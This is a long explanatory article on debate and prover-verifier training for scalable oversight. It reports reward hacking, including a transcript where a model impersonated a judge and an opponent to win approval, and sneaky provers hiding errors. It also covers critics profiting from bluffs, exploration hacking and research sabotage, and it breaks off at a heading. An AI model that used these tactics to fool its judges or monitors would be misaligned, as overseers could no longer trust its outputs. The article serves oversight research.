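# Do debate and prover-verifier games train AI systems to deceive their overseers?

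## How debate and prover-verifier games train a model

Debate and prover-verifier games are two ways to train an AI model when whoever marks its work is weaker than the model. In a debate, two AI systems argue before a judge (a person or a weaker model), and each system gets a reward when the judge sides with it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*. In a prover-verifier game, a strong model called the prover writes solutions to problems, and a small model called the verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, applied this game to large language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, building on an earlier design by Cem Anil and colleagues. Both methods are part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems on work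 that the supervisor cannot fully check.

### Why the checker needs help

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, the answer receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make highly rewarded kinds of answer more common. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or rank the answers, and a second model usually learns to predict their judgments and supplies the reward. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model judges the answers, so no person needs to read each one.

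Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that human ratings are expensive and tend to lag behind the model in training, while AI ratings are uneven in quality and easy to exploit. Some tasks are also harder to judge than others. Irving and colleagues start from tasks that a person can demonstrate. For other tasks, a person can only recognize a good result, such as a robot's backflip that they could not have programmed themselves. Still other tasks have answers with flaws too subtle for a person to find, even with the full explanation. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervision to get harder as the gap between system and overseer widens, so they plan to use AI systems to help with the overseeing.

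A weak checker lets some errors through and can also train the model to make more of them. Training pushes the model toward whatever earns reward, so if some kinds of wrong answer reliably earn it, the model will drift toward those. Researchers call this reward hacking. The model gets better at exploiting errors in the reward signal, while its performance on the task stops improving or gets worse. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) raises the worry that RLHF teaches a model merely to sound truthful when raters cannot tell true answers from false ones.

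Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style math problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They used the correct answers only for measurement. The model's reward kept rising, but its accuracy on problems held out of training rose to about 73 percent and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less accurate.

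In one of their transcripts, the model exploits its judge on a counting problem. A boss puts nine numbered letters, in order, on a secretary's pile over the course of a day, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the orders in which the remaining letters might be typed in the afternoon. The model answered 128, the number of subsets of letters 1 to 7, assuming that letter 9 is always on top of the pile after lunch. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders where the model counted one, and the correct total is 704. After its argument, the model went on to write in the voices of a judge and of an opponent named Bob, who "can't find flaws", although no Bob took part in this version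 of the training. The judge repeated the argument approvingly and voted for the answer.

Impersonation of this kind appeared in about 90 percent of the model's answers by the time training was 30 percent complete, while the judge's written evaluations shrank from around 3,000 words to 500. Such tricks may have spread so fast partly because a judge tends to have the same weaknesses on every question, whereas mathematical skill has to fit the question at hand. Kenton and colleagues offer this as an intuition, after finding that skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more readily than skill at getting the right answer. Some obvious fixes failed. When they showed the judge two solutions and asked it to pick the better one, the model exploited the judge even sooner.

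In their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesize that strong training against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something else in the process prevents it. Debate leaves the judge as it is and adds an opponent with a reason to expose those flaws. A prover-verifier game instead repeatedly retrains the checker on the answers that fooled it.

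### One debate, step by step

In the debate game that Irving and colleagues propose, two agents receive the same question and each states an answer, though their answers may be the same. They then take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to favor the agent that said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other side's loss.

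"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on vacation. One agent, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would probably choose Bob. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time, which the judge had not thought of. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them expects that no further statement would change the judge's mind, and gives up. Neither agent lists all the advantages of both places. The debate follows a single line of objection and reply, and each agent has an incentive to choose the most damaging move available. An agent that changes its answer partway through loses. If Alice drops Alaska and proposes Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was good enough to beat her first answer.

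The judge does not need to know as much as the debaters. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the method, Dario Amodei and Geoffrey Irving compared the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. People lack the time to judge millions of debates, so Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. After training, the model can give its opening answer without a debate.

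The two debaters are usually copies of one model, which trains against itself through self-play, so its opponent improves as it does. Go and chess programs became very strong this way. The rules of those games determine who won, but in a debate a judge decides, and the judge can be wrong.

Newer experiments often use a simpler format. In the debate version of the DeepMind study, one player solves a math problem and a critic writes a short reply arguing that the solution is wrong. The judge then votes eight times on whether the solution's final answer is correct. If six votes go to the answerer, it receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The two rewards always add up to one. A single model learns both roles under different prompts, and it can reason in private before it writes the text that the judge and its opponent see. Some runs add a third turn in which the answerer rebuts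 the critique.

### Assigned sides and consultancy

In many debate experiments, the experimenters assign the sides. They give one debater the correct answer to a question and the other an incorrect one, and each must argue for the answer it was given. Michael and colleagues ran debates like this with people as debaters. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained language models in a similar format, in which a debater had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Assigning sides guarantees a disagreement, which helps when testing a judge, but it also means that one debater in every debate can win only if the judge gets the question wrong.

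In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer the model would itself have chosen and the other must oppose it. Elasky and colleagues gave their critic more freedom by letting it decide whether to agree with the proposed answer, so both players could win or both could lose. The critic in the DeepMind training study has less freedom than that. It isn't assigned a false answer to defend, and its usual prompt even tells it to confirm correct solutions. But its reward goes up only when votes go against the answerer, so when the solution is right, the critic has the same incentive as a debater assigned the false side.

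To test whether having an opponent helps, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model (or person) argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. In the version Michael and colleagues used, the consultant had a 50 percent chance of being assigned the wrong answer and could write twice as much per turn as a debater, so that judges saw the same amount of argument in both conditions. They meant this to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which the judge can't trust the expert and nobody is there to contradict it.

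Consultancy is an easy baseline for debate to beat when half the consultants must defend false answers, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues themselves described that baseline as probably weak. Open consultancy addresses this by letting the consultant choose which answer to defend, so beating it is stronger evidence for debate.

### One round of a prover-verifier game

Prover-verifier games, as Kirchner and colleagues ran them, need ground-truth labels, which are independently known correct answers that a program can check each solution against. Debate can train a model without these labels, which is much of its appeal, since the tasks that most need oversight tend to lack them.

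Kirchner and colleagues split a set of grade-school math problems in half, using one half to train the verifier and the other to train the prover. In their main runs, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's. Each round of the game trains the verifier first. It trains on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, written by the original prover and by provers from earlier rounds, and learns to score the correct ones higher. Then the prover trains against this verifier. For each problem, a prompt randomly assigns the prover a helpful or sneaky role. The prover earns reward for solutions that convince the verifier, provided they are correct in the helpful role or incorrect in the sneaky role.

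Suppose the problem is to find the number of boys in a class of 24 that has twice as many girls as boys. The helpful prover might divide the class into three equal parts and arrive at 8. The sneaky prover might write that, since there are twice as many girls, the boys make up half of the class, and arrive at 12. If the verifier gives the second solution a high score, the sneaky prover gets a high reward. Such solutions are then added to the training data for the next round's verifier, which is trained to reject them. Kirchner and colleagues stopped each round once the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as well as the helpful prover's right ones. They carried only the collected solutions into the next round and reset both the prover and the verifier to their starting states.

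The procedure produces three models: a verifier trained against deliberate errors, a helpful prover whose solutions are meant to be easy to check, and a sneaky prover. Developers would use the helpful prover, but making its solutions checkable reduces its accuracy somewhat. To address this, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, kept the contest but had one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution so that a weak verifier can follow it. They also give the sneaky player the correct answer, so that it can avoid that answer without first solving the problem.

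### Who gains from misleading the checker

The two games reward their players for quite different things:

| Role | Earns reward when | Can it gain by misleading? |
|---|---|---|
| Debater free to choose its answer | the judge sides with it | Yes, but only when the judge errs |
| Debater assigned the false answer | the judge sides with the false answer | Yes, by design; it has no honest way to win |
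| Critic who receives one minus the answerer's reward | the judge votes against the answer | Yes, but only when the judge errs; against a correct answer it has no other way to win |
| Helpful prover | its final answer matches the label and the verifier scores it highly | Not with a wrong answer; faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer can still score well |
| Sneaky prover | its final answer is wrong and the verifier scores it highly | Yes, by design |
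| Verifier | its scores separate correct from incorrect solutions, according to the labels | No; it makes no arguments |

The labels keep a helpful prover from benefiting from a persuasive wrong solution, because a program compares its final answer with the known one. In debate, however, a debater that persuades a gullible judge of a wrong answer gets the full reward, since the only check on the judge's verdict is the opponent's chance to change it.

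Does training a model to win a weaker checker's approval teach it to mislead that checker? The model's intent mostly doesn't matter here. The reward depends on the checker's verdict, so a model that leads the checker to a wrong conclusion gets the same reward whether or not it has anything like an aim to deceive.

The question could be whether the answers people go on to use, such as the debater's opening answer or the helpful prover's solution, become more misleading as training proceeds. It could also be whether the game produces a skilled misleader in another role, either a critic that invents flaws or a sneaky prover that hides them, even if those answers stay sound. Brown-Cohen and Kenton care mainly about the answers. After training, they keep only the answerer's first response, and they accept that the critic may lie, much as a defense attorney argues for a client regardless of guilt.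 But in their experiment and in the one at OpenAI, a single model learned both roles, so it keeps whatever it learned as a critic or sneaky prover even when it is no longer prompted to play that role.

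## The case that competition makes honesty the winning strategy

A debater gains by misleading the judge only if its opponent fails to expose the deception. The case for debate is that the opponent will usually expose it. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others.

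A guessing game that Irving and colleagues built around a photograph shows why a lie might be hard to keep up. Two players can see the photo, but the judge can't. They can say anything, and each may also reveal one pixel, which is always genuine. Alice truthfully says that the photo shows a cat, and that the center of a small rectangle she has drawn is the cat's green eye. Bob is arguing for a dog, so he can't admit that it is an eye, and he calls it a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the thin rectangle. Everything Bob invents has to fit a picture that Alice can see too, and the dispute eventually comes down to a pixel that she can reveal. A detailed lie takes effort to construct, so to make the game fairer to the liar, the researchers usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information. OpenAI staff played the game informally,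 and the honest player tended to win, but this evidence is anecdotal because the researchers published no win rates.

### What the rules allow an honest debater to do

If the central claim is true, Irving and colleagues also hope that both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own). They hope that self-play can find such an equilibrium and stay near it. Finally, they hope that debate-trained models end up about as strong as models trained with no safety measures, because developers would otherwise have a reason to use the unsafe ones.

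Two of the rules favor honesty directly. First, players choose their own answers, so no one is forced to lie, whereas in a courtroom or a debating contest somebody usually has to defend the weaker side. If Alice opens with the right answer, Bob can agree with her and compete by giving better supporting points. Second, a player that doesn't know the answer can argue that the question is too hard to settle, and its opponent can try to show otherwise. The experiments with assigned sides described earlier drop the first rule, so they test the judge under conditions that the original proposal tries to avoid.

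The other rule is that exposing one flaw in an opponent's argument is enough to win, so a liar has to defend every statement it makes. Competitive human debaters instead lose points for each argument they leave unanswered, which encourages both sides to make many arguments. The one-flaw rule works less well when an argument combines many pieces of weak evidence, because one bad piece may not matter much. For those cases, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated their confidence in it. They thought this would need experiments, and they also worried that a judge might still believe one emotionally convincing point after seeing another refuted.

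Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both players when both are honest, but rejected the idea. Nobody has a definition of honesty to base the reward on. Debate also relies on Alice having an incentive to catch Bob lying, and with a shared reward the two could instead agree on lies that sound consistent.

Even if an honest equilibrium exists, training may not find it. Both debaters could become honest, get worse at catching lies, and then lose for a while to a copy that has started lying again. Keeping older versions as opponents sometimes prevents such cycles, but Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that guarantees self-play will converge. There is still good reason to train against an opponent that improves. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, Irving said that a Go program trained against an opponent of fixed strength soon learns habits that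 beat that opponent but lose badly to a strong one. Self-play keeps a debater from learning to exploit a fixed opponent, but the debater could still learn to exploit the judge.

### How a short debate can settle a long question

The theoretical support for the central claim is an analogy with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory they require. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast program that makes no mistakes and give the debaters unlimited computing power.

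Working alone, such a judge can settle only questions that are quick to answer, the class called P. If one agent proposes an answer and the judge checks it, they can settle any question whose "yes" answers have a quickly checkable proof, the class called NP. Now add an opponent who may reply. Write *q* for the question, *H* for the judge, *x* for Alice's statement and *y* for Bob's. Alice wins if

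∃*x* ∀*y*: *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

that is, if she can say something that leaves the judge convinced whatever Bob replies. Every further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the front of the formula. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question (as some fixed power of it), the game can settle every problem in PSPACE. This class contains all the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and includes perfect play in any board game of limited length.

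The proof uses a standard theorem that any PSPACE problem can take the form of such a formula. Alice makes every "there is" choice and Bob makes every "for every" choice. If the statement is true, Alice has a winning choice at each turn whatever Bob does, and if it is false, Bob has one. So with perfect play, the side defending the truth wins.

Counting primes shows how this works in practice. There are six primes up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice says there are seven. She must then say how many lie in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total, so at least one of them is false. Bob names a false half, Alice splits that half in turn, and they continue:

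| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she splits it | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5, so Alice loses. The judge has done four small additions and tested one number. If Alice had said six, she could have given the true count at every split, and Bob would have had no false half to name. Doubling the range adds one round, so a dispute over the primes up to a billion would take about thirty rounds. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) formally measures the judge's effort as the smallest number of bits of a debate that the judge must inspect to decide correctly.

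Bob's part is much harder than the judge's. To name the false half, he has to know how many primes it contains, and no known method counts them quickly in large ranges. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, and they don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. Debaters with realistic limits also face obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither side can find with the effort available.

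Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, recover part of the guarantee for debaters with limited computing power. Suppose a claim is true if most papers in a field support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so she must be lying about at least a sixth of them. Bob can pick a paper at random from those she counted as supporting, and he has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one she lied about, even if he doesn't know which ones those are. If Alice instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, Bob can object that a single mistake would overturn her conclusion, and win the debate. The dispute over the chosen paper may need to be broken down further, and Bob's odds shrink with each level. After three levels like this one, he has at least a 1-in-64 chance of ending on a false statement,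 so the debate has to run many times.

Under these rules honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for each player whatever the other does. This is stronger than being an equilibrium, and it holds for each question, not just on average. The result covers only claims that Alice can break into parts so that small errors in the parts don't reverse the conclusion. It also requires the judge to answer the final small question correctly, and people may not, since they tend to judge arguments by what they already believe.

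### The experiment with handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues tested the central claim on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. As the judge, they trained a small neural network to recognize a digit from 4 or 6 randomly chosen pixels of its strokes. They kept the judge fixed during the game, because training it then would have required the correct answers, which debate is supposed to do without.

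Two players saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels until the judge had seen 4 or 6. Neither player could fake a pixel, but the liar could choose ones that made a 5 look like a 6. The player whose digit the judge rated higher won. Both players chose their pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, so no model learned to debate in this experiment. The search tries out many possible continuations and prefers moves that tend to win. It ran 10,000 trials per move and had full access to the judge.

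In the main version, the liar had to commit to a false digit before play began. Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. In a harder version, the liar made no commitment and won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Honest side wins, liar not committed | Honest side wins, liar committed |
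|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

The gain from 59.4 to 88.9 percent that Irving and colleagues lead with comes partly from debate and partly from commitment. The judge alone had to choose among ten digits, while the judge of a committed debate chose between two. Uncommitted debate is the fairer comparison, because its judge also chose among all ten, and it added 15 points with 6 pixels and 11.5 with 4. Irving and colleagues see the additional gain from commitment as support for their theory, because a liar that has to declare its argument in advance leaves the honest player with fewer possibilities to rule out. Without commitment, the order of play also mattered. With 4 pixels, the honest player won 68.4 percent of games when it moved second and 51.0 percent when it moved first.

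The committed liar still won 11.1 percent of the 6-pixel games, mostly by arguing for an 8 or a 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that let players reveal only pixels belonging to the strokes. To show that a 5 is not an 8, the honest player would want to point at an empty spot where an 8 has ink, which the rule did not allow.

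The experiment uses search against a frozen judge in place of perfectly trained debaters, so it gives evidence about who wins when both sides play nearly as well as possible, and in this game the honest player mostly won. It doesn't show whether training would produce such play, or what would happen in language, where statements can be false. It also favors the honest player in a way that matters for longer arguments, because both players saw the whole image and the liar had no complicated reasoning in which to hide an error.

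### From winning debates to safe use

Even if honesty wins the game, a developer still has to turn that result into a model it can safely use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. This one concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline data center for perhaps twelve hours at a time and sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the data center. In the sketch, "honest" means giving correct answers.

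The argument's first claim is that training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could do noticeably better with any other strategy. This requires that models of realistic size can play that well, and that training leveled off there rather than at a weaker strategy.

Exploration matters because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model tries. If the model never tries a strong counterargument, its reward levels off and it looks fully trained. This may happen because good arguments are hard to find, or because the model avoids them on purpose, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, a debater might hold back a counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues therefore require an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. One idea is to freeze Alice and keep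 training Bob against her. If her reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence that she was already playing her best. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to get a robust guarantee. They also point out that more exploration may not help if the reward is faulty, since the model could find more ways to fool the judge.

The next claim in Buhl and colleagues' sketch is that a model playing near equilibrium gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′. The developer has no known answers to check this against, so the sketch compares debate with a hypothetical procedure, impractical to run, that would explore every argument and counterargument and have simulated human judges assess each line of dispute. The developer has to show that a single debate gives nearly the same result as this exhaustive procedure, and that the exhaustive procedure is mostly right. Random mistakes by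 the judges should average out over training, but consistent biases won't. Some truths may also be hard to establish through step-by-step argument, such as a researcher's sense of which project is promising. A false claim might pass if a debater uses one word in different senses in different parts of the argument and no judge sees those parts together.

To match the exhaustive procedure, the sketch relied on a then-unpublished debate design, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) published the following month in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice breaks her claim into parts, and Bob gives each part a probability of being true. Alice must then pick a probability that she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, so Bob wins if neither player can find a flaw. For every dishonest Alice there is a Bob who beats her on average, but he may need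 a strategy designed for her. This guarantee is weaker than the one Li and colleagues proved later. Three of the authors found an error in the main theorem of the first version and corrected it in a revision dated July 2026.

The third claim is that the system's error rate stays below a somewhat higher limit, ε, once it is in use, even though its questions may differ from those in training, or it may have behaved well in training only to avoid being changed. Buhl and colleagues propose to keep training the system during use, with a debate over every answer and action and an update to the model after every fixed number of steps, so that it faces the same pressure as before. This works only if an early mistake can't do great harm before the next update.

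Buhl and colleagues assume that the system uses every error within the limit as harmfully as it can. They argue that sabotage would take more bad actions than the error rate allows in one run. If a run involves 1,000 actions and one in a hundred may be bad, the developer should expect about ten bad actions and must show that ten are far too few to corrupt a paper unnoticed. As a further check, a separately trained copy debates the finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. Resetting the data center should stop errors from accumulating across runs. The argument would fail if separate runs could coordinate, or if the agent could mislead its readers over many papers without writing anything false.

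Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques, and name exploration as a major gap. One reader of the forum version, UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, argued that a complete solution to exploration hacking would mean getting a model to reveal anything it knows that people could verify, which may be nearly as hard as the whole alignment problem. Another doubted that two superhuman debaters would inform the judge rather than compete to manipulate the judge. An author was also unsure, but replied that a debater has less room to hide a manipulative claim among many others if it can lose over a single inconsistency.

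That reply is nearly untested on current models, because it depends on debates running long enough to narrow down to the inconsistency. In the June 2026 interview, Irving said that models arguing back and forth manage only a couple of turns before their accuracy decays, while people can keep going for dozens or hundreds. He also said that nobody can yet prove, even in a simplified setting, that current ways of supervising stronger models would work at scale.

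## The case that paying for the judge's vote rewards misleading the judge

In a debate, the truth of an argument affects the reward only if the opponent exposes a falsehood or the judge notices it unaided. When neither happens, a misleading move earns reward. Irving and colleagues listed this among their reasons to worry, and admitted that training a model to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive. They replied that other methods have this problem too, because models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning can already learn to fool their reward functions.

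The incentive to mislead depends on the player's position. A debater that knows the right answer and can choose it will usually do better by defending it. A critic facing a correct solution, or a debater assigned the false side, gains from even a small chance of fooling the judge. Irving and colleagues note that no real system will reach perfect play. They hope that debaters near the equilibrium would sometimes miss arguments but never mislead on purpose, and they call this hope "far from a solid argument."

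### What a bluff earns

Suppose that a critic receives one minus the answerer's reward, as in the DeepMind training study. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. The answerer is right in 75 percent of cases. An honest critic objects only to wrong answers and persuades the judge in 80 percent of those. When the answer is right it agrees, the judge votes for the answer, and the critic gets nothing. Its average reward is

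0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20.

A second critic does the same but also invents flaws in right answers, and the judge falls for one such bluff in ten. Its average reward is

0.20 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.275.

The second critic gets 37.5 percent more reward, although nine out of ten of its bluffs fail, so training will favor it. The failed bluffs don't lower its reward, because a critic that agrees with a right answer already gets the lowest possible reward. Under this rule, bluffing increases the critic's reward as long as the judge falls for some bluffs and doesn't become more suspicious of the critic's real objections. If the judge did become more suspicious, the critic's success rate against wrong answers would have to fall from 80 percent to below 50 percent before bluffing reduced its reward.

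The problem gets worse as the answerer improves, because the critic has fewer real errors to find:

| Answerer's accuracy | Honest critic's reward | Bluffing critic's reward | Share of the bluffer's reward that comes from bluffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.45 | 11% |
| 75% | 0.20 | 0.275 | 27% |
| 95% | 0.04 | 0.135 | 70% |

Even against the bluffing critic, the answerer does better by being right, as defenders of debate can point out. A right answer earns 0.90 on average and a wrong one 0.20, a gain of 0.70, compared with 0.80 against the honest critic. A developer who keeps only the answers might accept the smaller gain. But if the judge falls for bluffs as often as it accepts real objections, the answerer gains nothing by being right. This nearly happened in DeepMind's preliminary runs, where Kenton and colleagues found that a critic with no word limit soon won on almost every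 problem.

### Ways to make bluffing unprofitable

One remedy is to reward the critic for conceding. In the example, this reward would have to be more than 0.10, the critic's average reward for bluffing against a right answer, and less than 0.80, or the critic would concede to wrong answers as well. So the developer needs a rough idea of how often the judge falls for bluffs, and that rate may rise as the critic gets better at bluffing. If the developer takes the reward for conceding out of the answerer's reward, the answerer gets less than 0.90 for a right answer, so it loses more than it lost to the bluffs. If the developer adds it on top, both players gain when the critic keeps quiet about a wrong answer. Irving and colleagues kept the game zero-sum to prevent this kind of collusion.

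Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to punish any misleading statement that the other player exposes, even if the original question then goes unanswered. If the judge recognizes 30 percent of bluffs as false, a penalty of more than a third of a point per exposed bluff would cancel the gain from bluffing. The judge can miss some bluffs, but it must be able to tell a bluff from a sound objection that it can't follow. If it often confuses them, a large penalty will teach honest critics to stay silent. When the critic speaks last, as in the two-turn format, the other player can't respond, so only the judge can expose the critic's bluffs.

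A graded score might also discourage a losing debater from lying. In Go, a player who is behind may start a big, risky fight, because losing by a lot is no worse than losing by a little. Irving and colleagues expect a losing debater to take risks for the same reason, and lying is one such risk. If the judge scored debaters on a scale instead of naming a winner, a lie that made the debater's position worse on average would lower its expected score. Scoring on a scale requires more detailed judgments than a simple vote.

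Other proposals aim to give the judge things it can check. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, describes debaters that are "essentially trained to win," since their reward rises with the judge's confidence in their answer. According to the talk, this doesn't immediately lead to deception because the debaters have to back factual claims with evidence, such as links to scientific papers or code the judge can run. Elasky and colleagues similarly recommend rewarding critics for falsifiable checks over general disagreement. In their experiments, most failures happened because the critic or judge accepted the first model's way of breaking down the problem, or treated its claims and examples as verification. They also suggest asking the judge to compare the two sides' approaches before voting and to name the strongest check that would tell them apart.

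Elasky and colleagues also suggest that developers label a small sample of the questions they care about, and use debate only where the critic helps the judge do better than it would alone. Developers could use the same sample to measure how often the critic wins against correct answers. But this requires some of the ground-truth labels that debate was meant to do without, and developers can't label questions whose answers nobody knows.

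### Falsehoods the judge already believes

A debater can also exploit the judge's prior beliefs. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes, instead of whether it follows from the premises. Someone may accept that roses are flowers because all flowers need water and roses need water, even though the same reasoning would make a dog a flower. Irving and colleagues consider a debate in which Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. If Bob's refutation depends on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't, Bob can lose even though his argument is sound.

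They suggest five possible responses:

- Take a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges.
- Find out who judges well and give those people more weight. Earlier psychological research could partly predict belief bias from tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness.
- Change the conditions or the instructions. People have scored higher on science tests when the instructions asked what they knew and not what they believed. The evidence on time pressure is mixed.
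- Identify the questions that people can't judge reliably, and don't rely on debate for those.
- Train the judges, or let them improve with practice.

Majority voting helps only when each judge is more likely to be right than wrong. If each of five independent judges has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 68 percent of the time. If a shared misconception lowers each judge's chance to 40 percent, the majority is right only about 32 percent of the time, less often than a single judge. Debaters will also learn to influence the judge's biases, which Irving and colleagues think would help if biases are easier to reduce than to strengthen, and hurt otherwise. They leave open whether people judge well enough for debate to work, and Buhl and colleagues list good human input as one of the conditions of their safety case.

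### Misleading with true statements

Even an unbiased judge can end up with the wrong answer after hearing only true statements. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, show this with a simple model called feature debate. The world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The debaters can see all of them, while the judge knows only how likely each possible world is. The question is what value some function of the features takes, and each debater answers with a number between 0 and 1. They then take turns revealing one feature at a time, *N* each, and the judge updates its belief after each one by the rules of probability. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief scores higher.

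Kovařík and Carey leave out lies about features, reasoning that an opponent could point one out and the judge could check it. So when a debate goes wrong in their model, it is because of which facts the debaters chose to reveal. The judge also naively treats the evidence as if nobody had selected it.

If the answer depends on at most *N* features, optimal play always leads to the truth, because an honest debater can reveal all of them. If it depends on *N* + 1, the result can be as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that debate handles poorly.

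Some questions are unfair because one side needs a longer argument than the other. Suppose a machine works only if all ten of its parts work. All ten do, but the judge starts out giving each part an even chance of working. Each debater may reveal three facts. The honest debater shows three working parts, and its opponent reveals irrelevant facts, such as the color of the casing. With seven parts still unknown, the judge gives the machine a 1 in 128 chance of working. If the honest debater answered 1 (the machine works) and its opponent answered 0, the honest debater scores about −0.98, where the worst possible score is −1. The best answer for both players is 1/128, so debaters trained on questions like this would learn to say that a working machine is almost certainly broken.

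Other questions make the debate unstable. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of the ten parts work. If the judge gives each part an even chance of working, it stays at exactly one half until it has seen the last part, so neither side can move it and the best answer is one half, which is always wrong. If the judge thinks working parts are very rare, it will assume after each one that there are no more, so it will be confident in its answer but reverse it every time someone reveals another working part.

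Finally, a dishonest debater can waste its opponent's turns with distracting evidence. It reveals an unlikely problem that seems to settle the question, and the honest debater has to use a turn revealing an equally unlikely fact that resolves it. If each problem takes several facts to explain away, the honest debater runs out of turns and the judge goes with its first impression.

Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for such failures by reversing the order in which the debaters speak. If the outcome changes a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. In the digit experiment described earlier, the honest player's win rate with 4 pixels and no commitment changed by 17 points depending on who went first.

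They also find that debate works better in two cases. In the first, the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, like the pros and cons of buying a car. Each debater then presents its strongest points first, the order of speaking doesn't matter, and the remaining error depends on the evidence that nobody had time to present. In the second, the features' importance falls off quickly. If each feature can matter at most half as much as the one before it, and debaters reveal features one binary digit at a time, nine turns each are enough to reduce the error to an eighth of the largest possible difference.

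The model also leaves out general claims that the opponent can attack, which are what make the prime-counting debate work. If it allowed them, the honest debater could say that all ten parts work, and its opponent would have to name one that doesn't. The judge would check that part and find that it does. Kovařík and Carey think that such claims, and rules that hold debaters to them, are critical to the success of debate. But the judge then has to accept that the other nine parts work because nobody challenged them.

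### A judge who has learned to trust

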